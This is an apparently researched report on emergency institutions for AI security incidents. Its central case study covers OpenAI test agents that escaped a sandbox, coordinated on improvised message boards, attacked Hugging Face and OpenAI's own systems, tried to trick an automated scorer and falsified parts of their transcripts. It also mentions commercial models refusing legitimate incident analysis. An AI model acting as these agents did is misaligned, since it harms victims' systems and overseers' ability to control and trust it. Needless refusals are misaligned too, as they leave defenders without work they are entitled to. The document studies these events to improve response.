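# Emergency response institutions for AI security incidents

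## What AI security incidents are and what emergency institutions do

Governments maintain permanent institutions for emergencies that could happen at any time. Epidemiologists check laboratory and hospital reports for signs of new diseases, technicians measure radiation around nuclear plants, and computer emergency teams collect reports of break-ins and issue warnings. Governments also stockpile medicine, hold contracts with manufacturers, and keep lists of specialists who have agreed to travel at short notice. Similar planning for artificial intelligence is much newer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese government's emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The White House's AI Action Plan tasked the US National Institute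 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, with adding AI to the procedures of incident response teams.

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, someone uses one in an attack, or an AI system acts without instruction in a way that breaches or threatens security. The term excludes an error such as a chatbot inventing a court ruling, even if it causes harm. It also excludes near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

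### Target, instrument and source

An AI system can itself be the target of an attack. A thief would most want the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because whoever copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards. No frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has publicly confirmed such a theft. The closest incidents are losses of source code. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories of Mistral AI, a French developer, for roughly $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The files included internal code for training and fine-tuning models. Mistral confirmed that its software development kits were contaminated but said that the breach had not affected its core systems or user data.

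Attackers can also tamper with a model or pass off a counterfeit. On 7 May 2026 a security vendor found a repository on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that a script in the repository fetched password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The site showed more than 200,000 downloads, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of victims because somebody had "almost certainly" inflated it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

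In other incidents the attacker uses the model as a tool. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives the example of a state that opens several accounts with an AI provider and runs offensive cyber operations through them. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) distinguishes two such uses. A model can help the attacker deceive people, for instance by improving phishing, or it can increase the attacker's capacity by carrying out a whole campaign on its own.

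Finally, the AI system itself may be the source. DW defines AI agents as autonomous software systems that carry out real-world tasks to reach specific goals. Along the way, they can take steps that nobody asked for. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. US documents since October 2026 call this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". Loss of control, which is far more serious, means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

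Raunak and Cihon use only two groups: attacks in which the AI system is the object, and incidents in which it is the subject. The second group includes both misuse and malfunction, from help with a bioweapon to hallucinations and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. Emergency responders have good reason to separate misuse from uninstructed action, because different people can stop them. When a person misuses a model, the provider can lock them out and the police can pursue them, but there is no account to close if they run a downloaded copy. An agent that acts without instruction normally has an operator who wants it stopped and can switch it off. These measures help little after weights are stolen, because nobody can recall the copied files.

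Real events do not always fit a single role. In September 2026, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The copied models are the targets in that case, but Raunak and Cihon classify a similar case, distillation that produces an uncensored model, as misuse. The Hugging Face attack also fits more than one role, because it involved an intrusion at one company and a containment failure during a test at another.

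The definition of an AI security incident determines who gets called. For attacks on AI, Raunak and Cihon take their working definition from the playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, part of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers any occurrence that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems that depend on it, or of information stored on them. CISA used a narrower definition in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated attack. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes the added condition that the incident be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior and requires intervention". Read literally, this excludes a theft of model weights that leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Nelson notes a different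 gap in the working definition, which doesn't cover a model that merely deceives for an attacker.

### The stages of an emergency

Suppose a monitoring tool at an AI company flags an agent that has opened a connection to an unknown server, which is the detection stage. Preparation took place months earlier, when the company decided which logs to keep and who may cut a connection. During verification, an analyst works out whether the tool has misfired, the agent has permission, or something has gone wrong. Containment stops an incident from spreading before anyone removes its cause, so the analyst freezes the agent and isolates its machine. During recovery, engineers remove the cause, replace passwords and restore the service. Learning consists of the changes the company makes afterward.

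Verification is a separate step because most signals do not indicate an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the NIST handbook SP 800-61, distinguishes events, adverse events and incidents. An event is any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a user logging in. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a power failure. An incident endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or violates (or imminently threatens to violate) law or security policy. Establishing an incident takes further analysis. An AI agent that leaves its permitted environment could meet this definition by violating security policy, even if it damaged nothing.

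Emergency managers disagree about how many stages emergency management has. The usual American list has four (mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery) and dates to a 1979 guide by the National Governors Association, according to TechTarget. FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, teaches five overlapping areas (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery) and treats preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, equipping, exercising and correcting. *How Many Phases Are There in Emergency Management, 4 or 5?*, a column in Government Technology, presents the disagreement as evidence that the profession is still "in its tweens".

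NIST's handbook and the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) cover much the same work but divide it quite differently, and how it is divided matters for more than tidiness.

| Stage | SP 800-61, 2012 edition | SP 800-61, 2025 edition | China's Emergency Response Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Prevention and emergency preparedness |
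| Detection | Detection and analysis | Detect | Monitoring and early warning |
| Verification | Detection and analysis | Detect | No phase of its own |
| Containment | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond | Emergency response and rescue |
| Recovery | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover | Rehabilitation and reconstruction |
| Learning | Post-incident activity | Improvement, a part of Identify | No phase of its own |

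The 2012 edition arranged its four phases in a circle. Incidents were fairly rare then, and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and review it afterwards. Nelson and colleagues dropped the circle because recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait for lessons. In their model, lessons from every activity can be fed back at any time. The model also moves preparation out of incident response and into ordinary risk management.

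China's law makes monitoring and early warning a separate phase, and its last phase covers rebuilding communities as well as restoring services. The more important difference is that NIST advises organisations that can unplug their own machines, while a state has to act on other people's property. The law therefore includes powers that a company would not need. Under Article 12, officials may requisition equipment and premises in return for compensation, and under Article 20, an emergency command's orders carry the same legal force as those of the government that set it up. Article 3 sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four levels of severity. It does not grade public security incidents, the category that would seem to include a deliberate attack.

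An AI emergency calls for both kinds of arrangement. A company handles the first hours using its own logs and controls, and the state steps in when the harm reaches people outside the company or the company cannot cope. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, has already applied the law's four phases to AI.

### Three functions and the decisions they force

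Detection, reserves and rapid response do most of the work across these stages, and each obliges somebody to decide before the evidence is complete.

Detection depends on surveillance, the continuous collection and reading of signals in order to notice a threat early. The hard part is knowing when to sound the alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a signal is real, *L* the harm that an early warning would avert, and *C* the harm that a false alarm would cause. On average, a warning is worth issuing when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is ninety-nine times *C*, a warning is justified when the chance that the signal is real exceeds one per cent. These quantities are hard to estimate. There have been too few serious AI incidents to yield a reliable *p*, and *C* rises as false alarms accumulate, because people who have sat through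 several stop reacting to alarms. Monitoring many systems at once helps. Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across all of them.

Emergency institutions have to decide what to hold in reserve for threats that nobody has yet seen. A stockpile is a supply of goods that an institution buys and stores before an emergency. Surge capacity is people, production or computing power that it can call up quickly but does not hold idle. Either may supply a countermeasure, which is anything that reduces the harm of a threat once it exists, such as a vaccine or a software patch. The most effective countermeasures tend to be specific to a threat, and nobody can write a patch for a flaw before someone finds it. A planner therefore has to choose between general goods, which help a little in many emergencies,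 and the ability to make specific ones fast.

For AI, the reserve is likely to consist largely of people and equipment. Raunak and Cihon quote the Action Plan's mention of "fly-away kits" for incident response teams, which are a small stockpile. Nelson and colleagues say an organisation can employ incident handlers, contract them, or call on them when needed from a parent company, a business partner or the police. Staff can start at once, but the organisation also pays for them in quiet years. Outside help costs less to keep, but a specialist firm may have promised the same team to many clients, and one flaw in widely used software could affect all of them in the same week.

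Rapid response requires deciding who may act before the facts are known. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down in advance which roles have authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, noting that the leadership may reserve the gravest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for itself. Contracts can also settle whether an outside provider may deactivate a service immediately to contain an incident. The National People's Congress made the level of government nearest the event responsible for acting first. Under Article 17, the county government must act at once and report upward, bypassing the next level if necessary, and a higher government takes over when the county cannot bring the harm under control. Article 10 requires measures to be in proportion to the danger. Officials must prefer the option that intrudes least on people's rights and adjust as the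 situation changes. The duty to adjust limits how long mistakes last when officials act early on poor information.

Another way to speed up the decision is to set a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that starts a response or opens a reserve when it is met. This lets people argue about whether to act while conditions are calm. For example, under the frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend, a developer commits to particular safety measures if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. Zhang and colleagues compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and this kind of trigger does serve mainly to prevent an emergency. It also works only for dangers that somebody thought to measure.

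### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are not in themselves a system of emergency response. A NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 distinguished incident reporting from both information sharing and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, in several directions, among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to help prevent incidents. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It normally goes from company to government within a fixed period after the event, so that the authority knows what is happening. In incident response, the company's own teams and the affected parties work in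 real time to contain the incident, limit the damage and recover.

The counterfeit Privacy Filter illustrates the difference between information sharing, response and reporting. HiddenLayer shared information by publishing its findings, with advice for anyone who had run the files. Hugging Face responded by taking the repository down. A formal notice to a government body would have been reporting, which would not have removed the malware from infected machines.

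The same presentation warns against three design mistakes. The first is a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting duties, which would give companies a reason to keep quiet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, stays out of mandatory reporting. The second is a deadline too short for thorough analysis. But an authority that waits for a finished analysis gets its warning late, so a sensible rule would probably accept a rough first notice and a fuller one later. The third is assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. A ministry that receives prompt and accurate notice that an agent has got into a hospital's network still needs people who can remove it.

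## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's production systems without being told to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July. Both companies later published timelines, exact to the minute in places, that show who noticed each step, whom they told and who could have stopped it.

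### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and ran each agent in an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

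According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first warning came in late May, during earlier training runs, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents had improvised a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

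The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity knocked out an internal software service late on 4 July. A new alert the next day led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began a rebuild, which also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI told the service's vendor about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its own cyber evaluations on 7 July.

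People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times in six weeks, but the information didn't reach those above them. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI states that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI seems to have been undecided about how harshly to judge this. Its technical report concedes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says they "should have".

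Pausing the run in June would only have delayed OpenAI's testing, so even a small chance of a real breakout justified a pause. The staff on call may not have seen it that way, because the damage had so far stayed inside the company and the agents' assigned task was hacking. It is also unclear how much authority the staff had. OpenAI's plan after the attack includes clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI's account of these weeks mentions no outside institution, so apparently nobody outside the company was in a position to question its decision to continue.

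### The attack and Hugging Face's response

On 8 July the agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They also set up a new message board. An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

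Many of these agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the answers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they spent most of their effort finding out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. At the time, the defenders saw an intruder collecting passwords and had neither explanation for it.

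Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The earliest were preparations on other companies' systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44 per cent of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran commands on 41 production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

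Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, no person or system was connecting them and raising their priority. An AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts eventually linked enough of them to reveal the compromise, and the security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

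Hugging Face had all the authority it needed within its own systems. It closed the flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The clean-up was larger than the theft might suggest. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the company rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered fragments of test material across it, and defenders rebuilt any system where they could not tell these fragments from real malicious code.

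The investigators wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first unexpectedly refused because the safety filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure recommends that other defenders choose and check such a model before an incident.

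The attack did limited lasting harm. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how either company would manage an attack that disabled a hospital or leaked millions of records, where the victims would be members of the public with no security team.

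### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

Hugging Face had shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems but could not switch them off, and from 13 to 19 July they targeted OpenAI's internal networks. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

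The companies discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

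Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had told law enforcement and the public, but neither company mentions in its account an institution responsible for taking the traces from a victim and asking every AI developer whether they matched its machines. The match might have taken much longer if the agents had not left those credentials where OpenAI's staff would find them.

### Containment and the training pause

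Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

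Containment took ten days from the alert, even though conditions were favourable. The developer wanted to stop the agents, controlled the computers they ran on and had their weights. Responders can learn little from the attack about what they could do if agents had copied themselves elsewhere or if the agents' operator refused to cooperate.

OpenAI also decided whom to tell. In its first public statement, issued on 21 July and updated twice that month, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had caused the incident. It had found that agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services as part of the attack, and said it was notifying the owners of other affected services directly. It also briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published emergency guidance for everyone else on 28 July, twelve days after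 the incident was first disclosed.

Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. One of his readers replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. A prosecution might make developers more careful, but it would come long after the emergency and would not give victims anyone to call during an attack.

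OpenAI's broadest measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to deploy. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It attributed its tighter safeguards to the attack and to the capabilities of Astra, its next model. OpenAI chose the measures and the conditions for ending them, and the US government's practices for such incidents appeared only in October.

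Some of OpenAI's new rules address the mistake of 27 June. When one of the most severe alerts arrives, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, a run could continue if there was doubt about an alert. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

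OpenAI has also extended the software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It had not applied this monitoring to these tests, and it claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped little if responders had reacted as the on-call staff did in June, so the 30-minute rule may well matter more than the extra day of warning.

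### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI's 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood's 91-page investigation came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI covered its systems, response and plans, while METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, which is far more than outsiders normally see. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. They could not read everything, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications were small, and the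 investigators considered them easy to notice.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May or the response from 19 July onward, which fell outside the period. By agreement, it also did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

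There is therefore strong independent evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of how OpenAI's staff responded. OpenAI is the main source for who saw which alert, who decided to let the run continue and how quickly anyone acted. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was an adviser on OpenAI's side. Hugging Face's account partly supports OpenAI's, since the two companies give matching dates for the intrusion, but it cannot confirm what happened inside OpenAI.

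METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from giving outside investigators access. They acknowledge that this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter argued that if companies would not grant this voluntarily, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

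METR's own proposal is milder. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The voluntary approach has some merit. The investigators were at work within ten days of the discovery, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. But a company that invites investigators can also exclude its own decisions from the investigation, and emergency planners need to know about those decisions most.

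### Delays in other incidents

Other cases took longer to come to light. An incident occurred at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Anthropic, another frontier developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

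| Incident (2026) | Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI's role) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI was the victim | 5 August |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July |
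| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack within days because Hugging Face had a capable security team and chose to disclose it. A legal reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have changed little, since most of the delay came before discovery and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected the attack to its agents. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the government had to wait for someone to tell it.

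These cases don't show how often agents break their limits, because the list contains only incidents that someone found and made public. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Researchers can count failures in controlled tests, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. After the attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some comparisons. The 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, likewise do not give a failure rate for deployed products, because testers deliberately choose difficult situations and may remove safeguards that customers' versions have. Even a low failure rate in products would be only partly reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging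 Face were running in an internal test without those safeguards.

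## Disease surveillance and the international health alarm

After the attack on Hugging Face, no institution had the job of collecting traces of the attack from the victim and comparing them with what other companies had seen. Public health has had such institutions for generations. A doctor in a small clinic can report a strange illness, and officials on other continents may know about it within days. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, runs the international part of this system. Researchers have borrowed from the system for a six-phase model of tracking AI incidents.

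### From a clinic to a national alarm

Health agencies look for outbreaks in two ways. In indicator-based surveillance, officials count cases of known diseases and compare the totals with what they would expect for the place and season. They commonly raise an alarm when a weekly count is more than two standard deviations above its average. If a district normally has ten measles cases a week, with a standard deviation of three, they would raise the alarm at 17. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of weeks without an outbreak would exceed this threshold by chance. An agency watching ten diseases in each of 3,000 districts would get nearly 700 false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut that to about 40, but the agency would notice real outbreaks later.

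Officials can only count cases of a disease they have already named. Event-based surveillance can reveal a new disease because officials look for anything unusual, such as a news report of deaths in a village, a rumour on social media, or several pneumonia patients who all work at the same market. The information is messy, and much of it turns out to be wrong.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how disease surveillance works in the United States. A doctor or laboratory reports a case to the local health department, which investigates and informs the state. The state then voluntarily shares its data with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. There are about 3,000 state and local health departments. The CDC also receives near-real-time data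 on patients' symptoms from more than 85 per cent of non-federal emergency departments, and weekly results from about 1,500 sites that test sewage for viruses. A separate team scans social media and other unstructured sources.

Even with these data, officials told GAO that they still rely on "astute clinicians". A doctor who sees something odd can phone the health department, which may be faster than any automatic report.

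Verification usually means asking someone closer to the event. When H5N1 bird flu was spreading in American cattle, the CDC watched for unusual flu activity in areas with infected herds. If activity rose, its officials asked state or local authorities whether H5N1 was responsible. Once the CDC is confident, it can send a warning to more than a million clinicians, laboratories and officials through its Health Alert Network. It did this on 8 May 2026, after eight people linked to a cruise ship in the South Atlantic fell ill, three of them fatally, with a hantavirus that can pass between people.

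### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations set the rules for passing a health alarm between countries. The first version, from 1951, combined older treaties. In 2003 a new respiratory disease, SARS, spread to several continents and showed how outdated the rules were, so WHO's member states rewrote them in 2005. The new version covers any event that can spread disease internationally, and 197 states are now parties to it.

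Each country must keep a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a possible threat, they answer four questions from Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did nobody expect it?
- Is there a considerable danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a considerable danger that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

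According to WHO's *Reporting events*, countries should finish the assessment within 48 hours, and if the answer to at least two questions is yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. Under the flow chart in Annex 2, *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, countries must report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and human flu of a new subtype regardless of the answers.

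Officials can answer all four questions without knowing what is making people ill, and the cause of a new disease may take weeks to identify. A mistaken notice also does a country fairly little harm, because WHO does not normally make the information generally available to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that control measures are unlikely to work. Requiring a notice on weak evidence therefore makes sense.

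The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts when officials complete their assessment, according to *IHR brief 2*, so a country that takes a month to notice an outbreak can still meet it. Notification may also involve a political step. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it reports a confirmed case of an always-notifiable disease. But it may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before laboratory confirmation.

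Article 9 lets WHO act on reports from other sources, including the press, without waiting for the government concerned, but it must first try to verify them with that government. The government then has 24 hours to reply and provide any available information. Other countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, if they find cases that travellers have brought across a border.

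The Director-General, who heads WHO, decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, which is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and the government still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General can declare the emergency without the government's agreement once the committee has given its views.

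A declaration gives WHO limited power. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but states do not have to follow them. WHO cannot order a government to close a market or admit a foreign investigation team.

Until recently there was only one level of international alarm. On 11 March 2020 the Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic, but the word had no legal meaning under the Regulations. The amendments that governments adopted in 2024 added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level. It applies only to communicable diseases, and four conditions must hold:

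- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better-coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing emergency level. Such an alert might have been more useful, because a Director-General who must choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing has reason to wait until the evidence is overwhelming.

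Countries are bound by different versions of the text. The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, but eleven states rejected them. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, while Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected on political grounds, mostly concerning sovereignty. A WHO tally made after December 2025 shows the amendments in force for 184 of the 197 states. Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States were still bound by the previous version. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were bound by an even older one because they had rejected an earlier change to the timetable for amendments. The 2024 amendments were due to take effect for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia on 19 September 2026, but the Netherlands had rejected those too.

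The number of states bound by the new text has therefore probably risen since the tally. States not bound by it must still answer the four questions and notify WHO within 24 hours, since those duties date from 2005. They have not accepted the pandemic emergency level or the newer provisions on access to medical supplies and funding. The United States remains on the list of parties even though it has pulled back from WHO, because countries that are not WHO members can join the Regulations.

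### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19

In both of these outbreaks, the answers to Annex 2 pointed to an emergency well before the Director-General declared one.

| Step | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | 26 December 2013 | Early December 2019 |
| Someone reports an unusual cluster locally | 24 January 2014 | 27 December 2019 |
| WHO learns of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 (official notice) | 31 December 2019 |
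| Emergency Committee first meets | 6–7 August 2014 | 22–23 January 2020 |
| WHO declares an international emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic was a small boy in Meliandou, a village in southern Guinea. A local health worker reported a cluster of deaths four weeks later, but the officials who investigated suspected cholera. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations would have given an unclear result for cholera, because the deaths were serious but the disease was not unusual in Guinea and nobody had evidence of cases abroad.

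A French laboratory identified the real cause, Ebola, on 21 March, and the answer to all four questions became yes. Ebola often kills half or more of its patients, Guinea had never had an Ebola outbreak, the affected district borders Liberia and Sierra Leone, and travel restrictions were likely. Guinea notified WHO two days later, so notification was quick once officials knew the cause.

WHO then took 138 days to declare an emergency, which came 225 days after the boy fell ill. By then more than 900 people had died. New cases had fallen in the spring, and some responders believed the outbreak was ending. Internal emails later showed that senior WHO officials discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

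WHO and other organisations had been sending staff since March, so a response was already under way during the 138 days before the declaration. But the declaration brought political attention and money that the outbreak had not received before, and an earlier one would probably have brought them sooner.

COVID-19 moved through the system much faster. A hospital doctor in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases on 27 December, about three weeks after the first known patients fell ill. By 30 December the city's health officials were circulating warnings about pneumonia of unknown cause. Several patients were seriously ill, and a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a large city was clearly unexpected, especially in a country that had lived through SARS. Officials could therefore answer yes to two of the questions, even without knowing whether the disease could spread between people.

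WHO first learned of the cluster from a public statement by the Wuhan authorities and from reports on the internet, which is how event-based surveillance should work. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in the Regulations. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. By then, the police had reprimanded a Wuhan doctor for warning his colleagues.

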